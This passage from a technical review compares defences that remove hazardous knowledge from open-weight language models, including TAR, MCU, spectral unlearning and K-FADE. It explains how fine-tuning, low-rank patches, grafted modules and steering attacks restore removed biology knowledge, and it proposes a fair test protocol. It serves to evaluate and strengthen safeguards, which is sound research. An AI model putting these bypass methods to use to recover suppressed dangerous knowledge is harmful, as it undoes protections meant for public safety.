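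The experiments used low-rank training at ranks 8 to 64 only to confirm that unlearning and relearning concentrate on dominant components, and did not test low-rank or sparse patches against the MCU models. An attacker needs only a bypass that restores the right answers, so such patches might work against MCU even though they can change a matrix in only a few directions and the damage is spread over many.

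### Spectral updates

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, keep the usual unlearning losses and change the optimiser. Adam adjusts each weight separately. Their method treats the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix as a whole, splits it into rank-1 pieces and gives all the pieces the same size:

$$G=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the sizes of the pieces, and the update leaves it out. If a gradient has two pieces of sizes 100 and 1, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along the first as along the second, while the spectral update moves them equally far along both. Choi and colleagues prove that this is the steepest descent direction when an update's size is measured by the most it can stretch a layer's input. Calculating the split exactly at every step would take too long, so they use three existing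 optimisers that approximate it. SOAP worked best.

Like MCU, the method moves more of the unlearning into directions that ordinary training barely affects. Choi and colleagues don't make this comparison, but the similarity may partly explain why their models also recover more slowly.

To test recovery, they unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors, then fine-tuned the model on a random tenth of those, about 40 pairs. They measured how easily the model produced the rest of an answer when given a short beginning. With each of three unlearning losses, the spectral version had recovered less text by the end of the attack than the Adam version. Spectral NPO stayed close to a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. None of the other three defences was compared with a model that had never learned the removed material. The main text doesn't say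 whether the attack used full or low-rank training.

Choi and colleagues measured forgetting on WMDP but report no recovery attack in the main text. With NPO, spectral updates lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 40.9 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent with Adam. They also kept slightly more general knowledge, with a score of 55.8 per cent compared with 54.2 per cent with Adam and 58.8 per cent before unlearning. With RMU, the biology scores differed by only half a point.

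The claim that one spectral model is indistinguishable from a model retrained without the forgotten authors is too strong. Both models score 0.74 overall, but this is an average of three scores, and their privacy scores differ, at 0.85 for the unlearned model and 1.00 for the retrained one.

Spectral updates also change a matrix along many directions at once, so unlike with AntiDote, a rank-16 patch probably can't subtract the defence exactly. It would be interesting to repeat Zhong and Raghunathan's steering attack on such a model, because the attack removed only the 20 largest components of each change and might work less well if unlearning had spread the change more evenly.

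### Blocking later learning

Another approach would be to make the released weights hard to train on dangerous material, regardless of what the model knows. The theory in the previous section gives reason to doubt that this defence can last, because an attacker can often get around it by raising the learning rate or adding layers.

A graft is well suited to getting around a defence that blocks fine-tuning of the original weights, because it can include new parameters that the developer never adjusted. If the gradient for an existing matrix is zero, a low-rank patch to that matrix won't learn either, but a new module beside it may. Such a defence therefore needs separate tests against patches to the original weights and against added modules.

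### How small changes overturn a result

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues argue that small changes to an attack's set-up can overturn a claim of durability. For example, they found that TAR's resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on how the attack shuffled its training data.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this in an updated version of their paper and found the cause. A software library had ignored the random seeds they set, so their test attacks had shuffled the data only in orders already used to train the defence. After they fixed this, TAR still resisted nearly all the attacks for 500 steps, but its resistance varied beyond that. They also found that their retain data had contained a good deal of hazardous text, which had left the model vulnerable to certain prompts, so they cleaned the data and retrained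 the models.

Five hundred steps, with 64 passages per step and at most 256 tokens per passage, use at most about 8 million tokens, far fewer than the 92 million that Shilov and colleagues used against SGTM.

The later papers only partly answer the objection. Xiao and colleagues report the highest smoothed accuracy at any point in the attack, so the choice of stopping point can't make the defence look better. They also repeat the test on two other models and compare MCU with CIR at stages where both had forgotten the same amount. Choi and colleagues average their results over three seeds. Sanyal and colleagues try many attacks, but the margins of error in one of their tables are mostly 0.03 or 0.04. If these are percentage points, they are smaller than the effect of changing one reply among the 1,300 harmful test prompts, and can hardly measure how much the outcome varies between attacks.

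The four defences compare as follows:

| Defence | What it protects | Low-rank patches in the tests | Sparse patches in the tests | Never-learned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Knowledge removal, refusals | 2 of 26 biology attacks | None | None |
| AntiDote | Refusals | Used in training, unclear in testing | None described | None |
| MCU | Knowledge removal | None on defended models | None | None, but nearly independent test facts |
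| Spectral updates | Knowledge removal | Unclear | None described | Yes, on TOFU |

### A fair test

A test of the forum proposal needs the two models from the comparison in the first section, the one with the topic removed and the one that never learned it. Measuring how much information the first one contains can't replace the attack, since a model with none can still recover in a single step. Let $N(s)$ be the number of topic tokens that a patch with $s$ trained numbers needs to reach a chosen score. The useful quantity is the ratio

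$$A(s)=\frac{N_{\text{never learned}}(s)}{N_{\text{removed}}(s)}$$

If $A(s)$ is about 1 at every size, the removal is as good as never teaching the topic. If it is about 1 for full fine-tuning but much higher for small patches, the forum author was right that a small patch can exploit something full fine-tuning misses. If a small patch never reaches the score on either model, it may be too small to hold the facts.

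The *patch sizes* should range from a single row, through rank 1 and rank 16, to full fine-tuning. As a control for the row patch, another patch should change the same number of weights, scattered at random. The experimenter could pick the row with the largest gradient on topic text, without knowing where the damage is. Each patch size needs its own learning-rate search, or the comparison will repeat the problem in Yoon and colleagues' experiment.

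For the *data budget*, both models should get the same text in the same amounts, and the experimenter should report the whole recovery curve. The test questions should not appear in the training text or be multiple choice. The experimenter should also measure general ability after the attack, since a patch that restores virology but ruins the model's other abilities is of little use to an attacker.

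The main runs should have no *teacher* for the removed topic. They can still use the released model as a teacher on ordinary text, because every attacker has that model. Doing so would help keep the patch from causing general damage. A separate run with the intact model as a topic teacher would show how much of the OLMo result depended on having one.

Testers should use several random seeds, varying both the order of the training data and the patch's starting values. The usual practice of averaging over attacks understates the risk, because an attacker can try many times and keep the best result. Testers should therefore report the strongest attack as well as the mean. They should also include some attacks of a type that the defence wasn't trained against.

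This would be feasible on the small Wikipedia model that Shilov and colleagues used. Testing five kinds of patch with three learning rates and three seeds on two models would take 90 runs. If each run used as much text as Shilov and colleagues' longest attack, half of it biology, the total would be about $2.5\times10^{19}$ operations, or three times the computation needed to train the model once. For large existing models, a never-learned version is usually impractical, so the next best control is to split the forgotten facts into independent parts, as Xiao and colleagues did.

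### Measures outside the weights

A developer who keeps the weights private can protect a model without making it resist every patch. Users who reach the model only through the developer's servers can't graft anything onto it, and the developer can keep its filters in place and withdraw the model.

Many companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which could bring back a removed topic by accident or design. K-FADE, the method from *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, offers a way to deal with this. The host keeps the unlearning update and applies it again after the customer's training:

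$$W_{\text{served}}=W_{\text{customer}}+\Delta_{\text{unlearn}}$$

This saves the host from unlearning the topic from scratch for every customer. It presumably works less well the further the customer's training has moved the weights, so the host would still have to test the result before serving it. The customer can't remove the update because they never receive the weights.

None of this works after an open release. An attacker who has fine-tuned a downloaded model has no reason to reapply the unlearning update, and the developer cannot do it for them. Nor can the developer enforce filters, monitoring or withdrawal. Tamirisa and colleagues add that tamper resistance fails permanently once someone finds a way around it. Attackers can keep improving their methods for years, while the released weights stay the same.

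A developer who uses SGTM or GRAM can publish the model without the deleted module. This denies attackers the one graft that would need no training, but they can still train a replacement if they find the relevant text.
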